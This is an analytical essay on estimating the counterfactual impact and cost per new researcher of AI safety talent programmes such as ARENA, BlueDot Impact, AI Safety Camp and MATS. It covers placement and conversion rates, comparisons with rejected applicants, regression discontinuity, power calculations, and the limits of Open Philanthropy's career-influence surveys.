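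ARENA asked participants whether the programme had left them in a stronger position to work in technical AI safety, and the average answer was 8.6 out of 10. Participants also estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn on their own what the bootcamp covers in four weeks of teaching, with a fifth week for projects. If all 26 participants entered the field five or six weeks sooner as a result, the bootcamp would add between two and a half and three researcher-years.

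That estimate assumes that participants would have studied the material anyway. One participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation "for it to actually happen". Without ARENA, that person might not have learned the material, in which case a question about time saved would understate the effect.

### Plans before the course, careers after it

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* compares how many people worked on AI safety before the course and two years later. BlueDot offered places to 342 people in 2022 and judged from their applications and CVs that 18 already worked on AI safety. By early 2024, it had searched for each person online, sent out a survey, and found 123 who worked on AI safety roughly full time. That is a placement rate of 36% and an increase of 105 people.

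BlueDot then sorted the 105 into two groups based on their applications. Eighty-five had wanted to work in AI safety and had some idea of how to do so. BlueDot says it helped these people find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans, and BlueDot believes most would not be in the field without the course. If we count all 20, the conversion rate is 5.8%, about a sixth of the placement rate. If we count only 11, the smallest majority, it is 3.2%.

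BlueDot's method has several strengths. It counted everyone who was offered a place, including any who dropped out, and it used plans that people had written down before anyone knew how their careers would turn out, which are harder to distort than recollections. The searches also reduced the problem of missing replies, although BlueDot's staff had to decide what counted as a sign that someone's work was motivated by AI safety.

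Plans are still an imperfect guide to what people would have done without the course. ChatGPT made advanced AI a common topic of conversation between the applications and the follow-up, and some of the 20 might have changed direction because of that. They also had at least some interest in AI alignment already, since they applied for a course on it. But people often fail to carry out their plans. If one in ten of the 85 would have given up without the course, BlueDot added eight or nine researchers that its estimate leaves out.

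The cost per researcher depends heavily on which alumni a funder counts. At roughly £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000. That comes to about £1,200 for each of the 123 alumni in the field, or £7,500 for each of the 20 whom BlueDot thinks it may have converted.

The value of the 85 accelerated careers depends on how much time the course saved each person, which BlueDot did not estimate. If 20 new researchers each work for six years, they add 120 researcher-years. Bringing 85 people into the field six months sooner would add another 42, if none of them leaves earlier as a result. The 85 would also add 120 researcher-years if the course saved each of them about 17 months. An estimate of the months saved would therefore be nearly as useful as a better conversion rate.

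BlueDot's later headline figure is less informative. In 2026, BlueDot reported that 25% of its graduates land impactful roles within six months, but it did not define an impactful role or say how many graduates the percentage was based on.

### AI Safety Camp's 101 participants

Holton and Yagudin set out to estimate a conversion rate for AI Safety Camp. They thought a project of a few weeks could do little lasting good for established researchers, so they counted no benefit to them. They also assumed that the camp harmed nobody and that more AI safety research is good.

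Besides the survey, they tracked the careers of 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Enough time had passed for these people to publish, and all three camps had been online, so they were easier to combine than the earlier camps held in person. The number of successes falls quickly as the definition gets stricter:

- 67 had written something about AI or AI safety, including forum posts.
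- 48 had a publication in AI or AI safety.
- 21 had published in the field after the camp and never before it, leaving aside their camp project and any follow-up to it.
- 8 of those 21 had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field and had plausibly changed course towards AI safety after the camp.

The 21 people give an optimistic conversion rate of 21%, which assumes the camp caused every first publication. Removing the 13 with relevant research experience lowers the rate to 8%. This filter can wrongly exclude experienced machine learning researchers whom the camp persuaded to work on safety, and wrongly include beginners who had already decided to do so.

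In the survey, four of the 24 respondents (17%) believed the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Holton and Yagudin thought 17% was probably too high, since people with strong feelings are more likely to answer. The rate would be 1.6% (4 of 249) if the camp was pivotal for none of the people who did not reply, and 92% if it was pivotal for all of them, so the survey alone barely narrows down the true rate.

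Holton therefore relied mainly on the 8% from the tracked group. He was 70% confident that the conversion rate would be 5–10% if the camp continued in the same form. That range is narrow for a figure based on eight people. If the 101 are treated as a random sample, a standard 95% interval runs from about 4% to 15%, without allowing for mistakes about who changed course.

The assessors had links to the camp. Arb's directors are former participants, and the organisers paid Arb $10,000 for the work and commented on it before publication. The assessment's examples of typical researchers from the camp include Gavin Leech, who co-founded Arb, and Fabien Roger, who had gone on to Redwood Research. Holton says he investigated independently and had expected to find almost nobody whose path the camp had really changed. The assessment also includes the unflattering 1.6%, which an evaluator trying to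 please a client could have left out.

BlueDot's 20 are about a sixth of its 123 alumni in the field, and Arb's 8 are a sixth of the 48 participants with a publication. Both numbers depend on someone's judgement about other people's motives, so the similar fractions may be a coincidence. They are still a better basis than a placement rate for assumptions about similar programmes. Neither supports using the same fraction for MATS, whose fellows are further along when they arrive.

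### From a conversion rate to a cost

The camp's organisers had proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year. The number of participants, excluding project leaders, had grown from 32 at the fourth camp to 130 at the ninth, and Holton and Yagudin assumed about 100 a year. At a conversion rate of 5–10%, the camp would produce five to ten new researchers a year, at $6,000 to $60,000 each. Their summary includes only the two middle estimates, $12,000 and $30,000.

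They compared this with Long-Term Future Fund grants for people to build their research skills, which averaged $53,000 for a year. Even if every such grant produced a new researcher, the camp would cost about the same or less per new researcher. They also compared the cost of funding an existing researcher for a year, about $80,000, with a round figure of $40,000 for producing a new one. MATS called this second comparison a false equivalence, arguing that a funder cannot pay for good independent researchers unless somebody has trained them. It thought training and mentorship were scarcer than money.

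When Holton converted the camp's results into quality-adjusted research years, he thought his first figure of 333 per $1 million was similar to the Center for AI Safety's result for ML Safety Scholars, which was in fact 19. His revised figure of about 75 rests on a single cost, $30,000 per researcher, and an average of 2.25 quality-adjusted years from each. Using the same 2.25 for the other costs gives a much wider range:

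| Yearly budget | Conversion rate | Cost per new researcher | Quality-adjusted years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 10% | $6,000 | 375 |
| $60,000 | 5% | $12,000 | 188 |
| $300,000 | 10% | $30,000 | 75 |
| $300,000 | 5% | $60,000 | 38 |
| $300,000 | 1.6% | $188,000 | 12 |

The last row uses the survey's lowest conversion rate, which Holton and Yagudin did not carry through to a cost.

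These figures are not directly comparable with the Center's because Holton gave every researcher a topic weight of 1, whereas the Center's estimates for students include higher weights for some topics. If the camp's new researchers worked on topics with an average weight of 10, the 75 would become 750.

The estimate rests on eight people who seem to have changed course after the camp. Holton and Yagudin's main caveat is that these people may not have needed it, because the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety. If four of the eight would have entered the field anyway, the conversion rate falls to 4% and every cost based on it doubles. Arb could not tell how many would have, because it tracked only people who attended the camp and had no similar group who did not attend.

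## Comparing participants with applicants who were turned away

A programme that admits people who are already on their way into AI safety will report a high placement rate even if it has no effect on their careers. This is selection bias: the people a programme picks would have done better than others anyway. Fellowships select for motivation, technical skill and research experience, which also help applicants find safety jobs without a fellowship.

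Comparing participants with all rejected applicants does not remove the bias. Suppose a fellowship has no effect and admits the 50 strongest of 500 applicants. If 80% of those 50 would have entered the field anyway, compared with 30% of the other 450, the comparison shows a gap of 50 percentage points, and the fellowship seems to have produced 25 new researchers when it produced none.

*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* pools data from 14 grant programmes for academic scientists, run by six funders in Europe and North America. Of the researchers who won an early-career grant, 26% won a later one, compared with 15% of those who were rejected. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the 11-point gap among all applicants arose because funders had picked stronger researchers.

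Participants' opinions are not a reliable substitute for a comparison. NextBillion describes a farming advice service that users said they valued, but a randomised trial found that it had not improved their knowledge of good farming practice.

### What the programmes have published

In her 2026 audit, Laura Thomas-Walters used AI to find the published results of 17 talent programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp, and then checked every figure against the live page. She counted how many had published each of the following:

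- A comparison with rejected applicants, similar outsiders or a randomised control group: 0
- Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began: 0
- A fully loaded cost per outcome: 1
- The response rate of the survey behind their results: 2
- Caveats about method beside the headline figure: 2

She points out that all 17 score their applicants numerically, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so each could follow up with those it narrowly rejected.

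No programme appears to have published a comparison since. ML4Good, which was not among the 17, released its impact assessment in response to the audit and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort. MATS has used application data from five cohorts to analyse how it selects fellows. But the outcomes in MATS (2026) come from mentors' evaluations, alumni publications and an alumni survey, which cover only people it admitted.

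The largest public set of career data has the same gap. Chris Clay looked up more than 600 current and former fellows from nine programmes for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that around 80% were still working in AI safety. He asked for collaborators to help estimate how many would have entered the field without a fellowship, but Thomas-Walters could find nobody who had done so.

### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

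An applicant who scores 69 when the cutoff is 70 is probably similar to one who scores 71, partly because application scores are imprecise. If many more of those who scored 71 than those who scored 69 later work in AI safety, the programme is the most likely reason. Regression discontinuity uses this comparison to estimate the programme's effect.

The analyst needs each applicant's score, admission decision and later outcome. Thomas-Walters suggests measuring whether applicants work full-time in AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. She says a programme would need fresh consent or a documented legal basis to use applicants' details, because applicants gave them for a different purpose.

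The analyst fits one line to the outcomes of rejected applicants and another to those of participants, then compares the two lines at the cutoff:

effect at the cutoff = placement rate just above it − placement rate just below it

In an invented example, a programme admits applicants who score at least 70. Rejected applicants' scores are spread evenly between 40 and 70, and the share who end up in the field rises steadily with score from 15% to 45%. Participants' scores are spread evenly between 70 and 100, and the share rises from 60% to 90%. On average, 75% of participants and 30% of rejected applicants end up in the field, a gap of 45 percentage points. At the cutoff, the gap is only 15 points, from 45% to 60%. The other 30 points arise because people with higher scores do better with or without the programme.

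The estimate of 15 points applies only to people who score about 70. Nobody who scored 95 was turned away, so the data can't show what such people would do without the programme. Extending the lower line to a score of 95 would give 70%, but this assumes that the line stays straight.

The method also fails if staff raise a favoured applicant's score to get them over the cutoff, say from 69 to 71. Analysts check for this by looking for jumps at the cutoff in things the programme cannot have affected, such as earlier publications. One commenter on the audit, who has worked with ML4Good, objected that its camps admit everyone who meets a fixed standard rather than filling a set number of places. The method works equally well with a fixed standard, provided staff set it before they see who falls on each side.

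Some near misses get in later, which makes the measured effect of a programme smaller than the true one. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants to its summer 2026 fellowship had applied before. If 20% of near misses eventually join a programme, a true effect of 15 points shows up as a gap of 12. To correct for this, the analyst can group people by their first admission decision and divide the gap in outcomes by the difference in participation between the groups (12 / 0.8 = 15).

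Applicants who were narrowly rejected may also join a different fellowship. The comparison then measures how much better this fellowship is than the alternatives, which is what a funder needs to know when deciding on one grant. Adding up these estimates across fellowships would understate their combined effect, because each estimate assumes the other fellowships are still available.

### How many applicants it takes

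Small cohorts make all of this difficult. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. At the standard 5% significance level, a simple comparison of two placement rates, p₁ and p₂, needs this many people in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling a rate of 60% from one of 45% takes about 170 people per group (n = 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0225). Telling 60% from 50% takes about 385 per group, and 60% from 55% about 1,500. That last difference, five points, equals the low end of the conversion rate that Arb Research thought likely for AI Safety Camp.

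A regression discontinuity needs more people than a simple comparison because it compares two fitted lines at the cutoff, where each line ends and is least certain. If scores are spread evenly on each side, the variance there is four times that of a simple average, so the study would need about 680 people per group instead of 170.

Even MATS, one of the larger fellowships, is small for this purpose. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, it received 2,203 applications for summer 2026, made 126 offers and put 63 people on a waitlist. A simple comparison of the people offered places with those waitlisted has 80% power only if the true gap is about 22 percentage points or more. Getting 170 waitlisted applicants would take three such cohorts, and getting 680 would take eleven.

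Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff at an earlier stage would show almost no effect however good the fellowship was, although that stage seems to offer a much bigger sample. Language models scored applicants' materials, after which 804 people went forward to mentors and 1,187 did not. MATS found that mentors almost never chose people from the bottom tenths of the group that went forward, so nearly all applicants on either side of the cutoff went without the fellowship. A useful study would have to compare the last people each mentor accepted with the first people on that mentor's waitlist.

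Most programmes would have to combine many cohorts. LASR Labs, a research fellowship that takes 12 to 16 people at a time, would need at least eleven cohorts to reach 170 participants. ML4Good could reach that number in a year. It typically interviews about 40 people for each camp and admits about 20, so around 12 camps a year would give it about 240 participants and 240 rejected interviewees. A comparison using only one camp would probably miss any effect smaller than about 44 points.

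Thomas-Walters recommends pooling data across programmes, which would require the programmes to agree on what counts as an outcome. Pooling produces an average effect, so a funder could learn that fellowships work overall without learning which ones work.

### Lotteries and before-and-after comparisons

A lottery needs a smaller sample. Staff admit the applicants they are sure about, then draw lots for the last places among people they consider about equally good. Chance makes the winners and losers alike on average, so the analyst can compare them without fitting lines. If MATS's mentors drew lots within each of 60 pairs of candidates per cohort, three cohorts would be enough to detect a gap of 15 percentage points.

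Commenters on the audit disagreed about whether a lottery would be fair. One disliked the idea that the best applicant could lose a place by chance. Another replied that the ranking of good applicants is mostly noise, and that a programme could announce the rules in advance and give losers a certificate saying they had reached the draw. Limiting the lottery to borderline applicants resolves most of the first commenter's objection, since the clearly best applicants would still be admitted.

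Comparing the same people before and after a programme is easier, but it credits the programme with every change that happened in between. People tend to apply for career programmes when they are about to change career, so many would have moved during that period anyway. Analysts can subtract the change among similar people who did not take part:

effect = change among participants − change among non-participants

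This is called difference-in-differences. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that without the programme they would have changed by the same amount.

### What these designs have found elsewhere

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied Dutch grants of €250,000 for researchers who had recently finished a PhD. They tested whether early success itself makes later success more likely, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. Because the funder used a strict cutoff, they grouped applicants by how many ranks they were from it and compared the ranks just above and just below. MATS could align its mentors' lists of applicants at the cutoff in the same way.

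| Later outcome | Just below the cutoff | Just above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more in later funding than the applicants who narrowly missed out, but Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cutoff in publications or citations.

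An AI safety fellowship could help participants get jobs even without improving their research, if employers value its name. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how it had helped them, 30 mentioned a stronger CV and 32 mentioned better research or technical skills. A study comparing participants with applicants who were narrowly rejected should therefore measure research output as well as jobs.

Part of the Dutch gap arose because narrow losers applied for the next grant less often, though they had not left academia or moved abroad in greater numbers. If rejection discourages people, near misses do worse than they would have if the programme had never existed, so the comparison overstates its benefit. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* notes that many organisations send near misses the same letter as other rejected applicants. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful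 applicants how close they came, which might keep some good people in the field and would also make them a better comparison group.

The 14-programme replication found a gap of only two or three points in later grants, compared with 16 in the Dutch study. It cites similar patterns at the US National Institutes of Health and the European Research Council. But the size of the effect depends on the funder, so we can't use another programme's figure for MATS.

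An earlier study found that rejected applicants who later reapplied went on to produce more highly cited work than the winners, which might suggest that rejection made them better researchers. The replication found the same pattern but attributed it mainly to who reapplied, since rejected researchers were more likely to try again if their work was already well cited. Comparing only the fellows and rejected applicants who work in AI safety would introduce a similar bias, because the rejected applicants who entered the field anyway are probably the most able and determined of their group. The study has to follow everyone who applied, including people who left the field.

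*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) found a clear effect of training in Start-Up Chile, a government programme for new companies, using data on 3,258 applicants. Every participant received about $40,000 and shared office space, and about a fifth also won places in a school that offered monthly guidance and introductions. The school, combined with the basic support, increased the average amount a company raised from $37,000 to $112,000 and its average staff from 0.9 to 1.8 people. The study found no evidence that money and office space helped on their own.

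The estimates are uncertain because only 59 companies attended the school. Leatherbee also sat on the programme's advisory board. But the two rounds of selection made it possible to separate the effect of training from that of money. MATS could estimate the separate value of its extension in the same way if enough fellows apply for it and are turned down. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee also collected results for all applicants from the web, as Thomas-Walters proposes for AI safety, and used surveys as a check.

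The closest study to AI safety produced a null result that is hard to interpret. In 2024, Fodor and Tidmarsh published a difference-in-differences study of EAGxAustralia 2023, a conference for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They surveyed people before the event and six months after it, and found no significant effect on attendees' behaviour compared with people who had not gone. Commenters on *Case control survey of EAGx attendees* calculated that, with groups of 38 and 40 people, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it seemed to observe. An 80% chance would have required about 200 people in each group.

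One commenter argued that the method was unsuitable because the two groups differed at the start. This difference is a problem if it affects how much people can change, but not in itself. Another reader pointed out that many attendees already organised their lives around effective altruism and could hardly become more involved. They would show no change even if the conference helped them find a better job. People who were accepted but did not attend would have made a better comparison group. The organisers tried to survey them, but there were too few. Several years of conferences might supply enough.

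### Objections from the programmes

Ryan Kidd of MATS opposed randomising its admissions. He said that MATS's main clients are its mentors, who volunteer their time, and that the best of them want to work only with the strongest applicants. A weaker fellow would waste their time and might drive them away. This is a good argument against a lottery for every place. It is a much weaker argument against letting mentors toss a coin when they cannot choose between two applicants, and it is no argument against looking up what happened to the applicants they rejected.

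Kidd also thought the results would come too late. He expects human-level AI within a few years, and says MATS's most important results, such as new organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear. A lottery would take that long, but a study of past applicants wouldn't need to wait, because 18 months have already passed for everyone who applied before June 2025. Even a new study could inform large grants. Kairos's $50 million, for example, covers two years, so an 18-month result would arrive before the money ran out.

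Thomas-Walters told Kidd that MATS's focus on acceleration makes it easier to compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed admission, because analysts can observe how long each group takes to find a first job in the field.

The most serious objection to regression discontinuity is that it leaves out the best participants. The commenter who had worked with ML4Good guessed that the top three people at a camp often achieve more than the other 12 combined. They score far above the cutoff, so the method would never compare them with similar applicants who were turned away. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field without help, so the programme may make more difference to borderline applicants.

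Her answer is plausible but not conclusive, because a small change in a very productive person's career can be worth a lot. Suppose a programme raises a borderline applicant's chance of entering the field by 15 percentage points and a star applicant's by 2. If the star is ten times as productive, the programme gains the equivalent of 0.15 borderline researchers from the borderline applicant and 0.20 from the star. Thomas-Walters accepts that her design would help a funder decide whether a fellowship should take 70 people instead of 60, but would be less useful for deciding whether the fellowship should exist.

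One commenter warned that programmes could also run the analysis privately and publish it only if they liked the result. Thomas-Walters recommended that programmes publicly register their outcome measures and methods before anyone sees the data. She added that whoever classifies people's careers should not know who took part.

Kidd thinks Coefficient Giving's unpublished investigations of MATS could be better than an independent study, because the funder employs most of the field's best evaluators and judging research impact takes technical knowledge. Other commenters replied that expertise in AI safety is not the same as expertise in evaluation, and that publishing the investigations would let others check them. Technical knowledge would help the funder judge how good an alumnus's research is, but the funder would still need data on rejected applicants to estimate how much of that research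 depended on MATS.

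## Surveys that ask researchers what influenced their careers

A funder can also survey people who already do valuable work, rather than follow a programme's applicants over time. It can ask what led them to that work and count how often they mention its grantees. This method needs no admission scores or comparison group, and a single survey can cover books, conferences, student groups and fellowships.

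*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes the story of Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. At 14 he read a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction that led him to the forum LessWrong. He was later influenced by a summer programme for teenagers, the effective altruism group at Cambridge, and a careers call with 80,000 Hours that put him in touch with working researchers, some of whom he already knew. He nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but instead spent a year on three AI safety internships, after which Anthropic hired him. If a funder asked Nanda for his four main influences, he would have to leave some of these out.

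### Who answered the 2020 survey

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran its first survey between September and November 2020. It asked advisers in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people whose careers seemed likely to do a great deal of good. Advisers were supposed to recommend only people whom they would spend at least a few hours a year helping and whose future in the field they valued above a one-off donation of $150,000 to their second-favourite organisation.

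Of the 242 people invited, 217 (90%) replied, a very high rate for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours, though each respondent received $200 for themselves or a charity. Missing replies, the main weakness of programmes' own alumni surveys, could therefore bias the results only a little. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger concern, because some of the advisers worked at organisations that the survey covered, and people whom none of the advisers knew had almost no chance of being invited.

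Not all the respondents were AI safety researchers. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) sorted them by the work they seemed likely to do, and the categories included government policy, global priorities research and growing the effective altruism movement. Many were young and had no clear direction yet. Of all respondents, 39% had a doctorate or were studying for one, and 61% had attended one of 15 leading universities.

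Open Philanthropy wanted to survey people whose prospects had improved since mid-2017, so that the answers would reflect recent programmes. But newcomers usually took two to four years to become known to the advisers, so most of the influences in the survey probably date from 2015 to 2018, as Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways*.

The funder then gave each respondent a weight for the expected value of their career. Someone with a weight of 100 counted as much as two people with weights of 50. One adviser weighted all 217 people, others proposed different weights where they disagreed, and the survey team averaged the results. Most weights were below 100, but a few were far higher.

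These weights let the funder check whether a programme had helped the people it considered most promising, but they also add the funder's opinions to the data. People who had worked in the field for longer tended to get higher weights because they had had more time to impress the advisers, which favours older programmes over newer ones. To check part of this problem, the team left out the bottom 30% of respondents, about whom it knew least, and the main results barely changed.

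### Four measures of influence

Respondents first answered an open question by listing anything since their early teens that had raised their expected positive impact above what was normal for people of similar ability and background, such as siblings or classmates. They then picked the four factors that had mattered most. They saw a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups only after that, and rated how much each had helped or hindered them. Finally, they named the three from the list that had helped them most.

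The survey team turned the answers into four measures:

- **Top factors:** an influence's share of all the entries in respondents' lists of four.
- **Free-text mentions:** the share of respondents who brought up an influence anywhere in their answers to the open questions.
- **Impact points:** an influence's share of the points from the ratings of the 34 items.
- **Top influences:** an influence's share of the entries in respondents' lists of three.

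For impact points, "slightly helped" was worth 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10. The equivalent answers for harm were worth −1, −3 and −10. If a respondent ticked more than one answer for the same item, the team averaged the points.

Suppose a respondent reports that a book helped a lot, a conference slightly helped, and a student group both helped and slightly hindered:

- Book: 10 points
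- Conference: 1 point
- Student group: (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 point

The book gets 10 of this respondent's 12 points, or 83%. If the respondent has a weight of 50, the weighted scores are 500, 50 and 50. The team adds up each influence's scores across all respondents and divides by the total for all influences.

The values 1, 3 and 10 are a judgement. If the three answers were worth 1, 2 and 3 points instead, the book would get 3 points, the conference 1 and the student group 0.5, and the book's share would fall to 67%. The published scale favours programmes that matter a great deal to a few people over those that help many people a little.

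None of the four measures is clearly best. The lists of four show how a programme compares with everything else in someone's life, but the answers were so varied that the rankings depend on small numbers of respondents. The organisations ranked third, fourth and fifth on the unweighted version of this measure were each listed by fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents. Counting free-text mentions uses more of the data but gives a passing remark the same weight as a turning point. Impact points are the only measure that subtracts harm, although respondents reported little of it.

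The survey team recommended giving the four measures about equal weight. That is reasonable for a rough ranking, but it cannot remove errors that all four share. Open Philanthropy also planned to ask whether something else would have had a similar effect if a given influence had been missing. That question matters most for estimating counterfactual researcher-years, but none of the four measures uses an answer to it.

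### What respondents credited

The lists of four contained 867 entries. About 38% named a specific person, organisation, written work or discussion group. Many of the others were general, such as a supportive family or an altruistic temperament. Roughly half of all entries were clearly linked to effective altruism or related communities, though respondents knew that a funder of those communities was asking.

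Among the 34 listed items, organisations received 60–70% of the credit, books and other content 20–30%, and groups and forums 10–20%. When the team used the lists of four to include conversations with particular people, those conversations received about 30% of the credit and organisations' share fell to about 40%. Grants to organisations may pay for some of those conversations, since people meet at conferences and on fellowships, but a respondent who credits a friend may not mention the event where they met.

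University groups received 65–75% of the credit given to all groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40–55%. Rose took the uneven results among leading universities as a sign that groups at others, such as Princeton and MIT, might be able to do much more. But the four successful groups may have had unusual organisers or nearby research institutes that new groups will lack. A funder should therefore hesitate to assume that a new group at another university will do as well as the one at Oxford.

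No influence received more than 10% of the impact points, and the highest-scoring influence received about 40 times as many as the lowest-scoring. Before the survey, the team thought a few efforts might have had over 100 times the impact of the others. The results shifted the team towards thinking that impact was more evenly spread.

The scale explains some of that flatness. A respondent who owed their whole career to one fellowship could give it only ten times as many points as a blog that had helped slightly, and could choose "helped a lot" no more than three times. The lists of three and four compress differences even further because every entry from the same person counts equally. The team also didn't adjust the scores for the size or cost of each influence. If the highest-scoring influence cost 40 times as much as the lowest-scoring one, the two scored the same per dollar.

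The open question was clearly useful for checking whether the funder had left anything important off the list of 34 influences. Respondents named no popular influence that was missing. The closest was the blog Wait But Why, which mattered to only a few people.

### The 2023 survey

The 2023 survey, some of whose results appeared in March 2026, again asked people for their four main influences without a prompt. Behind the 60% who named a programme with funding from the capacity-building team are the answers of 329 people, including:

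| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research's bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship | 6 | 2% |

The 60% is the share of respondents who listed at least one influence that had funding from the team, not the share of credit due to the programmes it funded. If everyone listed four influences and each gets equal credit, those programmes' share could be anywhere from 15% (one entry each from 60% of respondents) to 60% (all four entries from those respondents). The Shapley value would divide credit more carefully, but calculating it would require far more information about each career.

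SERI MATS was the early name of MATS. Its 2% is weak evidence of the programme's influence today, because the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS had barely started. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, took part in MATS only in early 2023. MATS has since grown to about 120 fellows at a time.

Six people would be too few for a precise estimate even if the survey were recent. With a random sample of 329, six would be consistent with a true share from about 1% to 4%. One or two different answers could also change the order of MATS, Atlas and Redwood's bootcamps.

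Bergal thinks that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that newcomers now more often encounter the subject directly. If so, the 2023 survey results probably overstate how much effective altruism conferences and groups influence today's newcomers.

Nobody appears to have published a newer survey of what brought AI safety researchers into the field. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, 38 people at leading AI safety organisations suggested ways to prepare for a job, most often BlueDot Impact's courses, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS. These recommendations come from employers, who may know a programme by reputation or from hiring its graduates. They don't show what influenced the employers' own careers or what their staff would have done otherwise.

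### How the answers can mislead

Respondents may overstate the influence of a funder that could pay their next salary. In the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy's staff could see who had written each response. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second on the measures that used the list of 34, but 13th or 15th on those that used the open questions. Some respondents may also have been crediting it for other programmes it had funded. The survey team advised readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's ranking.

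Giving respondents a list changed the results for other organisations too. Local and university groups ranked first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, when respondents came up with their own answers, but fell to fourth or seventh when respondents worked from the list. In a sample of 50 people, about 20% left an organisation, work or group out of their top four factors but later ranked it above one they had included. A list can remind people of something important, but it can also lead them to report which organisations they like.

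Field-building organisations supplied some of the 2023 respondents, which could have raised those organisations' scores. Suppose 40 of the 329 came through university groups and 32 of these named a university group. Without those 40 respondents, the share naming a university group would fall from 25% to 17% (50 of 289). Coefficient Giving tries to correct for some of these problems when it uses the data, but has not published corrected figures.

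Other surveys suggest that how respondents are recruited can matter this much. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its own users in 2022, 61% called it the most influential effective altruism resource for their careers. In the 2023 survey, only 20% put it among their four main influences of any kind. The gap is partly due to the different questions and partly due to asking people who already use the service. In a 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement, 25% of respondents said the blog Astral Codex Ten had been important in getting them involved. The share fell to 17% after the analysts removed everyone who had reached the survey through the blog.

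Memory is another problem, since people are more likely to recall a retreat or a fellowship than a gradual change of mind. They may also infer what helped them from how their lives turned out. In *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox used data from a randomised trial of job training in the United States to compare participants' opinions of the training with statistical estimates of how much it had helped people like them, and found no relationship. But participants rated the training more highly if they had received more intensive help, had better results afterwards or had improved more since before it began.

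Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, extended the test to three programmes. Participants' opinions were essentially unrelated to the estimated effects in two of them and modestly related in the third, where the question was worded differently.

If AI safety researchers judge programmes in the same way, they will give too much credit to long, intensive fellowships and to whatever came just before a successful period. They may be more used to thinking about counterfactuals than the people in those trials, and Open Philanthropy's instruction to compare themselves with siblings and classmates probably helped. But their task was harder, because they had to compare influences from many years instead of judging one recent programme.

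The most serious limitation of both surveys is that they concentrated on people already doing valued work or likely to do it. Someone who joined a student group, disliked it and became an accountant would not have received an invitation. Rose notes that the 2020 survey captured very little about people who left this career path or never started on it. A low level of reported harm among respondents is therefore weak evidence that programmes rarely put people off.

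### Why a share of insiders is not a conversion rate

80,000 Hours cites the 60% result to support its claim that "fieldbuilding works". The result suggests that funded programmes play a part in many careers, but it doesn't show how often they change one, because the surveys sample people in the field. Calculating a conversion rate requires data on everyone who took part in a programme.

Imagine a field of 200 researchers, all of whom answer a survey honestly. They are asked about a large network of student groups and a small fellowship:

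| | Student groups | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who name it | 50 | 4 |
| Share of the field | 25% | 2% |
| Total participants | 5,000 | 20 |
| Researchers who would not have entered without it | 10 | 2 |
| Conversion rate | 0.2% | 10% |

The student groups have more than 12 times the fellowship's share of mentions but a fiftieth of its conversion rate. They could still be the better use of money. At $200 a participant, they would cost $1 million, or $100,000 for each additional researcher, compared with $250,000 for the fellowship if it spent $25,000 a participant. A funder could not have worked out either cost per researcher from the shares of 25% and 2%.

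A survey can still give a rough upper limit on a programme's effect. If 25% of a field of 1,000 people name student groups as an influence, the groups probably brought in no more than 250 of them. This assumes that the respondents are representative and that everyone the groups brought in would name them. The true number could be much lower, because people often name programmes even when they could have entered the field without them.

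Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, says that one of the funder's career grants and a fellowship at the research organisation GovAI were very important to his career. He thinks he would probably have entered AI governance anyway, but more slowly. His colleague Catherine Brewer guesses that knowing people at Oxford who were thinking about AI safety led her to take it seriously about six months earlier. Someone like Hazell could count towards the 60% without raising the conversion rate.

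## Dividing credit when several influences mattered

Julian Hazell credits both a career grant and a GovAI fellowship with helping him into AI governance, so the grantmaker and GovAI could each report him as a success. A funder who adds up every programme's successes will count people like him more than once.

### How much the programmes overlap

The best public data on overlap between fellowships come from Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers nine programmes that he thought could lead directly to a job. Of the 647 fellows whose LinkedIn profiles he examined, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one beforehand and 72 afterwards, so about 13 had done both.

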